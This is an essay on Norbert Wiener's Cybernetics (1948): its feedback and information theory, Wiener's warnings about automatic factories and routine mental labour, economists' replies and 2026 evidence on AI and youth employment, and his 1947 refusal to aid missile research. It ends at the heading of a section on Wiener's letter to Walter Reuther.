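# Norbert Wiener's Cybernetics (1948) and its early warnings about automation

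## Feedback and information, the ideas on which the book rests

In *Cybernetics* (1948) the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed a single science of control and communication in machines and living things. Most of the book is technical, covering statistics, feedback, computing machines and the nervous system, but in a few pages of the introduction Wiener warned that the new science made factories without workers possible and would lower the value of routine mental labour. He returned to the subject in a popular book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), and in 1961 he added two chapters to *Cybernetics*, one of them on machines that learn. The warnings grew out of the science, since what Wiener had come to believe about nervous systems during the Second World War led him to think that a computer could serve as the nervous system of an automatic plant.

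### From anti-aircraft guns to a new science

Wiener was born in Columbia, Missouri, on 26 November 1894 and died on 18 March 1964, according to EBSCO's *Norbert Wiener* (2023). His father schooled him at home. He had a mathematics degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate at eighteen, as the physicist Freeman Dyson recounted in The New York Review of Books in 2005. He spent his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His achievements in pure mathematics included a rigorous way to describe whole families of irregular curves, which prepared him well to think about the path of an aeroplane under fire.

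By the start of the war, aircraft flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The shell's flight could take up to 20 seconds, according to the historian of science Peter Galison, whom Sina Najafi interviewed for *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003). Extending the plane's present course in a straight line fails once the pilot starts to dodge. But his ability to dodge is limited. Too sharp a turn will knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and under the strain of combat he will probably fall back on the manoeuvres he learned in training. His path therefore has statistical regularities, which Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to exploit.

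The better Wiener and Bigelow's early predictors followed smooth curves, the more violently they oscillated when a curve had a small roughness. The two men concluded that no one design was best for every curve, and that the right compromise depended on the curves' statistics. Given those statistics, they could express the average squared error of any prediction method as a formula. They then minimized that error using the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics that finds the best function for a purpose. The same method gave them the best filter for separating a signal from noise. Andrei Kolmogorov had independently solved a version of the problem in the Soviet Union in 1941. *Noise Filtering and Prediction in Biological Signaling Networks* (2016) traces the work from both men to the navigation computers of the Apollo programme.

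The predictor failed as a weapon. Wiener reported only that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved paths. *Noise Filtering and Prediction in Biological Signaling Networks* adds that officials thought the device too complicated to produce in wartime and ended the project in 1943. Galison, in his interview with Najafi, gave a more damaging reason: Wiener never got it to work more than a couple of seconds ahead. The army took a simpler system from Bell Laboratories, but in The New York Review of Books Dyson doubted that the choice mattered much, since neither system could reliably bring down aircraft until shells with proximity fuses arrived in 1944. These accounts are broadly compatible. Still, Wiener and the officials who watched the machine found it uncanny that it seemed to anticipate, by a few seconds, what a man was about to do.

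The failed work was also useful for theory, because gunners and pilots were parts of the system and Wiener and Bigelow had to describe them in the same mathematical terms as motors and gears. They came to think that much voluntary movement depends on feedback, and they took the idea to the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, whose monthly dinners on scientific method at Harvard Medical School Wiener had attended for years. The three published "Behavior, Purpose, and Teleology" in 1943.

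Others soon joined. Rosenblueth presented the ideas in New York in 1942 at a meeting sponsored by the Josiah Macy Foundation. In the winter of 1943–44, Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton. The series now known as the Macy conferences followed, with ten meetings between 1946 and 1953 according to *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008). The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and the members included anthropologists such as Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson.

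The field had no name until the summer of 1947, when Wiener's circle settled on "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman. "Governor" has the same root, and Wiener meant the name partly as a tribute to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on the governors of steam engines. He later learned that others had used such a word before him. According to American Heritage's *1948 Fifty Years Ago*, André-Marie Ampère and a Polish writer named Trentowski had coined similar terms in the 1840s. Wiener wrote the book at the request of a Paris publisher, Hermann, while in Mexico, where Rosenblueth had moved. It came out in October 1948.

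### How feedback works

Feedback means measuring what a system has done and using the difference between that and the intended result to correct its next action. Engineers knew about feedback well before Wiener. *Self-oscillation* (2011) traces the term to the radio pioneer Ferdinand Braun in 1909 and the engineering theory to Harold Black's negative-feedback amplifier and Harry Nyquist's test for stability. Wiener openly drew on an existing textbook of control engineering, and he added the claim that the same description fits animals.

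Wiener's first example is the steering engine of a steamship. The helmsman turns a wheel, and a steam engine moves the tiller, which turns the rudder. A linkage opens the engine's valves whenever the tiller's angle differs from the wheel's, and closes them as the two come into line. If friction holds the tiller back, the valves stay open, more steam enters, and the force grows until the tiller moves, so nobody needs to know the amount of friction in advance. But if the correction is too abrupt or comes too late, the rudder overshoots. The next correction overshoots further in the other direction, and the mechanism starts to swing wildly, which engineers call hunting.

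Wiener argued that picking up a pencil works in a similar way. Hardly anyone knows which muscles the movement requires, and even an anatomist could not perform it by willing each contraction in turn. A person wills only to have the pencil. The nervous system then needs continuous information, from the eyes or from the sense of position in the joints and muscles, about how far the hand still has to go, and the movement steadily reduces that distance.

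The mathematics of the simplest case takes three lines. Let X be the command, and let A stand for what the motor does to its input, so that an input of Y produces an output of AY. The feedback measures the output, multiplies it by a number λ, the feedback coefficient, and subtracts the result from the command. So the motor actually receives

Y = X − λAY

Moving the last term to the left gives Y(1 + λA) = X, or

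Y = X / (1 + λA)

and the output of the whole system is

AY = [A / (1 + λA)] X

A motor that on its own would act as A now acts, with its feedback, as A/(1 + λA).

If a motor has A = 100 and a feedback coefficient λ of 0.1, the system multiplies its command by 100/11, or 9.09. If wear or a heavier load halves the motor's strength, A drops to 50 and the system multiplies by 50/6, or 8.33. A 50 percent loss in the motor therefore reduces the output by about 8 percent. When λA is large, the multiplier is always close to 1/λ, here 10, so it depends mainly on a number the designer sets and only slightly on the motor's condition. The feedback also reduces amplification, in this case from a factor of 100 to about 9.

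That calculation leaves out time. Suppose that the motor simply passes on its input one step late, and that the command stays at 1. Each output is then 1 minus λ times the output before it. Starting from an output of 0, the first six steps look like this:

| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
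| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.63 | 3.44 | −4.16 |

With λ = 0.5 the output settles near 0.67. With λ = 1 it swings between 1 and 0 forever, and with λ = 1.5 the swings grow without limit. The formula still gives a resting value for λ = 1.5, 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, but the system never comes to rest there, because each correction is based on the previous output and multiplies the distance from the resting value by −λ.

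Wiener treated the general case by letting A depend on the frequency of the signal. A delay can shift a wave so far that it comes back inverted, and subtracting an inverted wave adds to the original. For a pure delay, he found that the feedback coefficient must stay below 1, which agrees with the table. Other systems remain stable with far more feedback. Some are unstable with any amount, and one of his examples is a ship whose automatic steering turns the rudder at a speed set directly by the error in course. The steering works once the designer adds a second feedback, from the angle of the rudder, and Wiener noted that real ships used this arrangement. He suspected that the body does the same, with slower reflexes of posture supporting each deliberate movement.

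### Do nerves work this way?

Wiener opens his chapter on feedback with two neurological patients. One has tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis. His muscles are strong, but he no longer receives signals about where his legs are, so he watches his feet as he walks and falls over when blindfolded. The other has an injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. He seems well at rest, but when he reaches for a cigarette his hand swings past it, then past it again on the way back, until the movement is nothing but a violent oscillation.

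The second case was the better evidence because Wiener and Bigelow inferred the symptom before they had heard of the disease. They knew from engineering that excessive feedback makes a machine hunt, so they asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot and oscillate when they tried to do something like pick up a pencil. He answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor, and that it often went with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener called this "a most significant confirmation", though he limited the hypothesis to "at least some voluntary activity". The match was only qualitative, since the theory predicted an oscillation but not its speed.

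In the summer of 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth tested the feedback idea quantitatively in cats. They detached a thigh muscle, fixed it to a lever under known tension, and loaded it until a tap set off clonus, a rhythmic spasm. They treated the spasm as a feedback system that had broken down. From separate measurements of how long single nerve pulses took to travel each part of the loop, out to the muscle and back through the spinal cord, they calculated that the loop should oscillate 13.9 times a second. The spasms they recorded ranged from 7 to 30 a second, but most lay between 12 and 17. The frequency also depended less on the load than they had expected, and more on the properties of the loop, which is roughly what should happen if the loop sets the rhythm.

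The agreement was good, with some reservations, though Wiener called it excellent. The loop behaved like the simple systems of the theory only when the two men measured nerve activity by the logarithm of the number of pulses, a scale they favoured because the recordings looked more regular on it. Wiener thought the work too hurried to publish without further experiments, and he accepted that these "might amount to a refutation". In 1961 he wrote that the role of feedback in biology was well established. Part of that role is homeostasis, in which a system keeps itself stable through feedback. The body holds its temperature, blood pressure and blood chemistry within narrow limits in this way, mostly more slowly than it controls movement.

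The philosophical claim that accompanied the physiology was more open to attack. The 1943 paper defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that one may interpret as "directed to the attainment of a goal", where the goal is a final state that the object reaches in relation to something else. The definition does not mention a mind. Galison recounts in the interview with Najafi how the philosopher Richard Taylor replied in 1950 that this would include almost anything, such as a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by. Wiener and a colleague accepted that a roulette wheel with a weighted rim was purposeful, but called it passive, unlike a guided missile, which acts to correct its own course. Their reply preserves the distinction that an engineer needs, but Taylor had a point that the definition may not capture what people ordinarily mean by purpose. The argument about factories does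 not depend on settling this, since a machine that keeps a furnace at the right temperature replaces the man who used to do it whether or not it has purposes in Taylor's sense.

### Measuring information

A system can correct an error only if information about the error reaches it. Wiener and Bigelow therefore came to regard control engineering and communication engineering as one subject centred on the message, whether it travels by wire, lever or nerve. They needed a way to measure how much information a message conveys.

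The unit of information in *Cybernetics* is one choice between two equally probable alternatives, such as heads or tails, which engineers now call a bit. A message that picks out one of eight equally likely possibilities carries three units, because it settles three such choices. If a continuous quantity is known only to lie between 0 and 1, a measurement that narrows it to an interval of width w gives −log₂ w units, so an interval one eighth wide also gives three. A message that can take only one form carries no information, so it is most efficient not to send it.

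Noise limits the amount. Wiener worked out the case where a message of average power a arrives with random noise of average power b added to it, both with bell-shaped distributions. What the receiver learns about the message is

½ log₂ [(a + b) / b]

A message three times as strong as the noise carries one unit of information, and one fifteen times as strong carries two. Without noise, the amount would be infinite, since a perfectly exact measurement has endless digits.

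Wiener tied this measure to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Information, he wrote, measures how organised a system is, and is the negative of entropy. Just as the disorder of an isolated physical system tends to increase, no operation on a message can on average add information to it. Wiener also applied the comparison to Maxwell's puzzle about an imaginary gatekeeper who sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones and so seems to create order without doing work. The gatekeeper must get information about each molecule as it approaches, and in physics getting information always disturbs something. In time, the random motion of the surroundings would make him useless.

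The binary unit also gave Wiener a reason to compare computers with brains. He reasoned that the cost of recording a number on a single scale grows with the number of positions that must be distinguished. Ten units of information on one scale require 1,024 positions and cost about 1,023 times some basic amount, while ten separate two-way switches hold the same information for about 10 times that amount. He concluded that a good computer should consist of many simple on-off elements, and a nerve cell, which either fires or stays at rest, seemed to him to be such an element. In 1940 he had recommended to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, a machine that would use binary arithmetic and electronic tubes and need no human intervention between the entry of the data and the final result.

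Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories reached much the same measure of information and published it in July 1948, three months before *Cybernetics*. It is hard to say how independently the two men worked. History of Information's *Norbert Wiener Issues "Cybernetics", the First Widely Distributed Book on Electronic Computing* treats Wiener's work as independent, while *Noise Filtering and Prediction in Biological Signaling Networks* reports that Shannon travelled to MIT every few weeks during the war to talk with him. Wiener himself wrote that the idea had come to several people at about the same time, including the statistician R. A. Fisher; Shannon, who was thinking about codes; and himself, thinking about noise in electrical filters. He also credited von Neumann with a suggestion behind his formula for continuous quantities.

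### Reception, and the faults Wiener admitted

*Cybernetics* sold surprisingly well for a book with so much mathematics. The American edition went through at least five printings in 1948, according to History of Information, and *Time* reviewed it that December. Karl D. Stephan, citing Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), reports that sales had passed 22,000 by the end of 1949. American Heritage jokes that it was a book "that millions bought and dozens finished", and Kline thinks many buyers never read it.

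During the 1950s cybernetics attracted research money in fields from engineering to sociology, but by the late 1960s the hope of uniting them had faded. Dyson argues in The New York Review of Books that this happened because Wiener wrote mostly about continuous signals, while Shannon's theory was much easier to use and suited the digital machines that were about to take over. Today, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) observes, people often take cybernetics to be mainly about feedback control, which is much narrower than Wiener intended.

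The first edition was full of mistakes. The Paris printers set the type, the American publisher photographed their sheets, and the misprints stayed in every printing until 1961. A biographer quoted in American Heritage complained of "wrong mathematical statements, mistaken formulas, splendid but unrelated ideas". In the preface to the second edition, Wiener conceded the typographical errors and "a few errors of content". These errors do little harm to the feedback formula, which a reader can check in a minute. More seriously, he admitted that the simple feedbacks of the 1948 book, in which doubling the input doubles the output, had turned out to be "far less simple and far less linear" than they first appeared, and he now thought the subject needed different mathematics. Engineers had absorbed the basic ideas so completely in thirteen years that he mainly worried that the book might seem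 trite.

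## The automatic factory and the falling value of routine judgment

Wiener's warning about work takes up less than two pages of the 1948 introduction. It immediately follows a proposal for artificial legs that would let the wearer feel the ground, and begins in the same practical tone.

### The argument of 1948

Wiener had long thought that a fast computer was in principle "an ideal central nervous system" for automatic machinery. The computers of the 1940s took in numbers and gave out numbers, but he thought a computer could just as well take in readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, and use its output to drive motors. Strain gauges would measure what the motors had done and feed the results back to the computer, giving the machine something like a person's sense of where his arm is. Wiener believed engineers could already build machines of almost any elaborateness this way.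 How soon they could build a factory without workers depended, in his view, only on their willingness to put in the kind of effort that had gone into radar during the war.

Wiener wrote that mechanical labour has most of the economic properties of slave labour, without the direct cruelty. The owner pays to buy and run the machine but pays it no wage. Anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions, so a free worker who offers exactly what the machine offers cannot earn more than the machine costs. Wiener called "competition" the key word. A mechanic who repairs the machines does not compete with them, and may well earn more as more machines come into use.

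Wiener's historical example is the steam shovel. No American labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with it. Suppose that a steam shovel costs $30 an hour, counting fuel, driver and purchase price, and digs as much as 50 men. An employer will then pay each man at most $0.60 an hour, which is the machine's hourly cost divided by the number of men it replaces. If a digger needs $5 an hour to live, he keeps his job only where the shovel does the work of fewer than six men, such as in a trench that is too narrow for it. Even a man who digs twice as fast as the others can ask for only $1.20.

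The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, and Wiener expected the second to devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". He noted that skilled carpenters, mechanics and dressmakers had survived the first revolution to some degree, and that skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second. But he thought that once the second revolution was complete, people of average ability or below would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

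Wiener's conclusion that most people will have nothing to sell goes further than his premises, which support only the claim that the price of routine decisions will fall. The conclusion also requires that most people have only muscle and routine decisions to offer, and Wiener did not argue for this. A nurse's aide or a barman, for example, also sells company and attention. Wiener was describing the end of the revolution, so good employment during its first few decades would not refute his conclusion.

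Wiener also did not think that losing such work was necessarily bad. He wrote that it might be a very good thing for machines to take over menial and disagreeable tasks, or it might not, and added, "I do not know." He was sure only that judging the new machines by the money they saved could not be good.

### The economists' replies

Economists have long argued that machines need not leave people without work, because a worker who is worse at everything can still be worth hiring. Suppose that the machine in the example can also lay bricks, but replaces only 10 men at that job. It beats a man at both jobs, though by less at bricklaying. If machines are scarce, it pays to put them all to digging and hire men to lay the bricks. This is the argument from comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made about trade between countries in 1817.

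Having a comparative advantage does not guarantee a worker a living wage. If a machine does the work of ten bricklayers and anyone can rent one for $30 an hour, a bricklayer cannot earn more than $3. If machines are so scarce that they rent for $300 an hour, he can earn up to $30. So comparative advantage protects a worker's living only while machines stay scarce, or while there is some job at which they are bad enough. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some kinds of haulage, but once lorries were cheap, that work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

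A second reply relies on history. Wyonch (2026), writing for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, points out that each major wave of technology brought predictions of mass unemployment that did not come true. New jobs and products appeared, and higher productivity raised real wages, which increased demand and created more work. This is a good reason to distrust any particular forecast of disaster, including Wiener's. But the mechanism depends on new jobs that people can do and machines cannot. A steam shovel could only dig, so a digger who lost his job could move to factory work, but engineers could move Wiener's control computer to another industry by writing new instructions. New jobs therefore help displaced workers only if those workers learn them before machines can do them.

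The third reply is that when a machine makes a product cheaper, customers may buy more of it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that higher productivity in an occupation can raise or lower employment there, depending partly on how strongly demand responds to price. If a machine halves the hours of labour in each unit, employment holds up only if sales double. Sales of some products will, but a company with 10,000 employees will not pay them twice as often because the payroll has become cheaper to calculate. And if a machine takes over the whole job, extra sales create no work in that occupation. Owners and customers will still spend the savings on other things, which supports jobs as long as people are needed to make those things.

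All three replies hold under some conditions, and Wiener's introduction discusses none of them. They tend to fail together, when machines are cheap and plentiful and can do nearly every job that an ordinary person could move to. Wiener assumes something close to that when he writes of "taking the second revolution as accomplished."

### Which jobs, and how soon

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, asked Wiener to write about what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. Markel disliked the draft and asked for another. The paper then wanted the first draft back so that it could combine the two. Wiener was in Mexico by then and gave up, because someone would have had to search his office at MIT. The independent scholar Anders Fernstedt found the second draft among Wiener's papers in December 2012, as Markoff recounts in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*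 (2013), and the paper printed excerpts in 2013.

The essay explains what Wiener meant by routine better than the book does. A clerk who multiplies on paper follows memorized rules, which is logically no different from moving the balls on an abacus. A desk calculator is a mechanized abacus, and an electronic computer is a much faster and more complicated desk calculator. So when a machine takes over the sums, it replaces no real thought. Roughly speaking, Wiener wrote, a machine can do anything people can do in a clear and intelligible way. He admitted that nobody could yet say when the machine would also be cheaper, but he expected the routine factory worker to lose so much value that "he is not worth hiring at any price". If factories went on valuing people as they did, the result would be "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

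Wiener gave the subject a full chapter in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which he revised for a second edition in 1954. In the 1954 text he describes a car factory in which a computer runs the assembly line from a tape of instructions. To drill a frame, a photoelectric device steers the drill towards a spot of paint until the drill comes to rest against smooth metal lugs that mark the exact position. Instruments check the result of each step and send it back to the computer. Wiener also answered the objection that computers cost too much. He argued that the large scientific machines cost hundreds of thousands of dollars largely because nearly every one was a new design, and that a smaller one, good enough for a factory, would probably cost a few thousand in moderate production.

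The 1954 text also identifies which jobs would go first. Automatic control had already spread through continuous-flow industries such as canneries, paper mills and steel-rolling mills. It was also common in oil refining and other dangerous processes, where engineers would rather plan for an emergency than rely on the excited judgment of whoever was on the spot. Assembly lines would be automated next.

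Wiener expected automation to displace office workers too. Much of a factory's cost accounting starts as data from the production line, which could go directly into a computer, and outside correspondence could arrive on punched cards. "The machine plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor", he wrote, because it replaces low-level judgment in both.

Wiener thought that the corner grocery and the corner garage were safe. Some businesses are too small to afford the machines, and in others the work varies so much that nearly every job would need a new tape. The size of the fields and the variety of crops and weather also gave farm labourers some protection. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with his 1948 conclusion that people of average attainments would have nothing to sell, because a garage mechanic may well be such a person and, by Wiener's own account, still has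 something to sell.

Wiener's "rough estimate" was that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to come into full use. A war with a major power such as Russia would shorten that to less than five. The army would take men from the factories, and the government would pay for machines to replace them, much as it had paid for radar, which took about two years to reach the battlefield in a highly effective form. After the war, industrialists would know how to build automatic plants and could buy surplus equipment. The resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". In a letter to the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, quoted in Portside's *Why Trade Unions Should Fund Automation* (2018), Wiener gave the same range and thought war could bring mass industrial unemployment within two years.

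These forecasts all date from the first edition. The *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* quoted them on 18 August 1950, three days before the book came out, in an article that Afflictor reproduces. The newspaper also quoted Wiener on a "decade or more of ruin and despair". The 1954 chapter lacks that phrase but keeps the prediction about unemployment. In the revision, Wiener added that he had since attended two large meetings with business managers, that many of them understood the dangers, and that he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic". Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint, finds the second edition more philosophical and less political, and misses the bluntness of the first. He is not surprised that a publisher preferred a different focus at the height of McCarthyism.

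Some managers took Wiener's warning seriously. Time magazine reported that he repeated it to the Society for the Advancement of Management at a dinner in Manhattan around 1950. A vice president of Remington Rand said the company's UNIVAC computer could work out a complicated payroll for 10,000 people in 40 minutes, but he was confident that industry always adopts new tools gradually. Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, was less sure. He calculated that machines could replace 78.4 percent of the men in factories with more than 100 workers, but only 16.5 percent of white-collar staff, and he expected machines to replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years.

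### What happened between 1950 and 1970

The forecast of mass unemployment was wrong. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 59 million American civilians had jobs in 1950 and about 79 million in 1970. Average unemployment stayed below 7 percent in every year between, whereas it had reached about a quarter of the workforce in the worst year of the Depression. Even factory employment was higher in 1970 than in 1950.

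Many workers did suffer. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* estimates that a first wave of automation, beginning in the 1960s, eliminated over a million factory jobs, including 160,000 held by members of Reuther's union. But it concludes that automation did not raise overall unemployment by nearly that much.

Wiener believed that events were proving him right. In the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics* he wrote that the dangers had "risen well above the horizon", and in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". He wrote the preface around the time of a recession, when nearly 7 percent of the workforce was unemployed. By 1969 the figure had fallen to 3.5 percent, although factories had not become any less automated. A temporary slump therefore explains the unemployment of 1961 better than Wiener's theory does.

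Wiener's forecast can be partly excused because the great war that he expected to speed up automation never came. The Korean War began two months before his book appeared, but it was not the contest with a major power that he had in mind, and it led to no crash programme for automatic factories. His peacetime estimate of ten to twenty years was still too short, even for the engineering alone. Wiener thought that the problem of giving machines senses was "already effectively solved". That was true of thermometers and pressure gauges, but building a machine that could find the right part in a bin of mixed parts was much harder. He did concede that engineers would still have to invent some devices to do the work of a hand guided by an eye.

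### Evidence from 2026

The spread of generative AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 offers a better test of the claim about routine mental work. The largest body of evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over or assist with their tasks.

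Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

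Some of the details fit Wiener's argument closely. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, but was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with a task. Wiener drew the same distinction with the word "competition". The young workers affected were in jobs that depend on codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught, and this resembles what he called routine in 1949. Experienced workers did better in jobs that depend on knowledge picked up in practice, much like the skilled carpenter who outlasted the first industrial revolution. Wiener's reasoning, like the steam-shovel calculation, also suggests that wages should fall towards the cost of the machine, but base pay barely changed, and the employers in the sample mostly adjusted by hiring fewer beginners.

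It is less certain that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it did. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. AI is probably part of the explanation, though the data do not show how large a part.

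The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI will raise productivity nearly as much as Brynjolfsson expects, according to Fortune (2026). This is only partly reassuring for workers, because economists usually reply to Wiener that productivity gains raise wages and demand. A technology that took over some jobs while adding little to output would create few new ones.

Canada shows no broad effect of AI on employment. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, groups jobs by their exposure to AI and by how likely AI is to complement the worker. Employment generally grew in every group from November 2022 to December 2025. Growth was weaker for people under 30 and for those without a bachelor's degree, as Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes, but Mehdi and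 Frenette found it difficult to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the labour market.

A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

Canada may be at an early stage of adopting AI. Wyonch reports that about 19 percent of Canadian businesses use it, up from 12 percent a year earlier and 6 percent the year before that. At that level of use, both Wiener and his critics would expect the effect on national employment to be small.

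## What Wiener thought society and scientists should do

Wiener predicted that average people would have nothing to sell, and he offered a one-sentence remedy: "a society based on human values other than buying or selling". He thought reaching it would take planning and struggle. He hoped the struggle would stay on the plane of ideas, and wrote only "who knows?" about what would happen otherwise.

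Wiener's argument about wages implies that people whose labour will not pay for food and rent must live on something else, such as a share of the machines' profits or a payment from the state. His introduction does not choose between these or name the values that should guide society. The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, finds those values in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. There Wiener wrote that justice requires the freedom to develop one's full human possibilities, rules that stay fair when two people change places, and good will towards everyone. He added that the state must not infringe freedom more than it needs to. These principles rule out leaving displaced workers destitute, but they do not settle who should own the factories. They do not require abolishing markets either, and Wiener's most concrete proposal, made to a union leader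 in 1949, was for a business that would sell machines.

### Why the market would not correct the harm

Wiener knew that many Americans expected free competition to put such things right. In Chapter VIII of *Cybernetics* he described this as a belief that the market had homeostasis, so that selfish bargaining would end in stable prices and the greatest common good. He thought the evidence was against them. He argued that the market is a game, covered by the theory of games that von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had developed. The theory often gives a definite best line of play for two players, but when there are many, the players gain by forming coalitions, and usually no one coalition is bound to last.

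Suppose three traders, A, B and C, must divide $90 by majority vote. A and B agree to take $45 each. C then offers A $50 and keeps $40. B, who now has nothing, offers C an even split, which leaves A with nothing. No division can last, because at least one trader always has money that the other two can vote to take. Wiener saw the same pattern of betrayal in business, politics, diplomacy and war, and concluded that there is "no homeostasis whatever."

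Economists would reply that prices do stabilise many markets. If wheat is too expensive, some goes unsold and sellers cut the price, and if it is too cheap, buyers run short and bid the price up. This is feedback in Wiener's sense, and it can go wrong in the way he described. Suppose farmers grow s extra bushels the next year for every dollar the price is above its resting level, and buyers take d more bushels for every dollar the price falls. A price that is $1 too high this year will then be s/d dollars too low next year. If s/d is 0.5, the error halves every year. If it is 1.5, the swings grow, as they do in a motor with a delay and too much feedback. Economists worked this out in the 1930s and called it the cobweb model. Whether a market has homeostasis therefore depends on how strongly farmers and buyers respond to price, and Wiener gave no figures for either.

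His argument from coalitions is weaker still. In the $90 game two players can take the third one's money, while a group of traders can usually only refuse to trade or hold out for a better price. If sellers conspire to raise a price, each of them gains by secretly undercutting the rest, so the treachery that Wiener deplored helps their customers. In 1963 Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved nearly the opposite of what Wiener expected from games with many players: under standard assumptions, as the number of traders grows, the only outcomes that no coalition can upset are the ones competitive prices would produce.

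But a market with homeostasis can still settle on a wage too low to live on, such as the digger's $0.60 an hour in the steam-shovel example. If wages really do fall that far, Wiener's conclusion that the market will not repair the harm to workers holds even without his game theory.

Wiener admitted that few people are as clever and ruthless as von Neumann's players. He thought most were sensible and fairly kind about things they could see for themselves. In a small country town, a man who keeps cheating his neighbours meets so much disapproval that he eventually leaves. In a large society, the powerful can protect themselves with wealth, privacy, libel law and ownership of the press and radio. Wiener considered this ownership the most damaging protection, because a society cannot correct an error that it does not hear about. Profitable newspapers and stations drive out the others, rich owners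 spread the opinions of their class, and people who want power seek control of the press and radio. He wrote that a country newspaper might still gather its own village gossip, but it bought its national news and political opinions ready-made.

Wiener offered no measurements to support this, and his own career counts somewhat against it. A national magazine printed his attack on military research, and Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that hardheaded businessmen were listening to him. The small town is also a doubtful ideal, because neighbours with the power to drive out a cheat could also use it against anyone else they dislike. That power is hard to reconcile with the freedom he called for in 1954.

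### The missile letter of 1947

The bombing of Hiroshima made Wiener doubt whether he should continue doing science. In October 1945 he told a friend, Giorgio de Santillana, that he had seriously considered giving up research because he saw no way to publish without his inventions reaching the wrong hands. The historian David Noble reports in *Forces of Production* that Wiener also wrote a resignation letter to MIT's president that month but never sent it.

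A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* in January 1947. He argued that scholars customarily share their results, but Hiroshima had shown that doing so is not always innocent. Spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that someone would use the weapon, and he thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He would publish nothing more that "may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He conceded that his protest was only "pro forma", since the company could get the paper from the government, but he was using the request to put the moral question to other scientists.

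The letter soon led Wiener to withdraw from a Harvard conference on computers that the Navy was helping to sponsor. After promising to speak there, he had turned down a post on a computing project in California, which he expected the military to take over, and he felt that he could not reject one military connection and accept another. He withdrew about two weeks before the conference. The organiser, Howard Aiken, crossed out his name on the printed programmes, and reporters at once asked why. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) admitted that he had not thought out how deeply the letter would commit him, and that he would probably have refused the California post anyway because he did not fancy himself as an administrator.

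James Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, an article for the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but "utopian". He argued that nobody can tell which results will have military uses, so a scientist who suppresses some must suppress all. This goes too far, because a missile designer's request is a clear case even if others are not. Fenwick made a stronger point when he asked why killing civilians with missiles was worse than killing them with ordinary bombers. He also pointed out that scientists, including Einstein, had brought the atomic bomb to the government's attention, so Wiener could not put all the blame on the military. Wiener was also wrong about what missiles could do. By 1954 the US Army was deploying guided missiles to shoot down bombers, which had been the purpose of his own wartime predictor.

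### The letter to Walter Reuther

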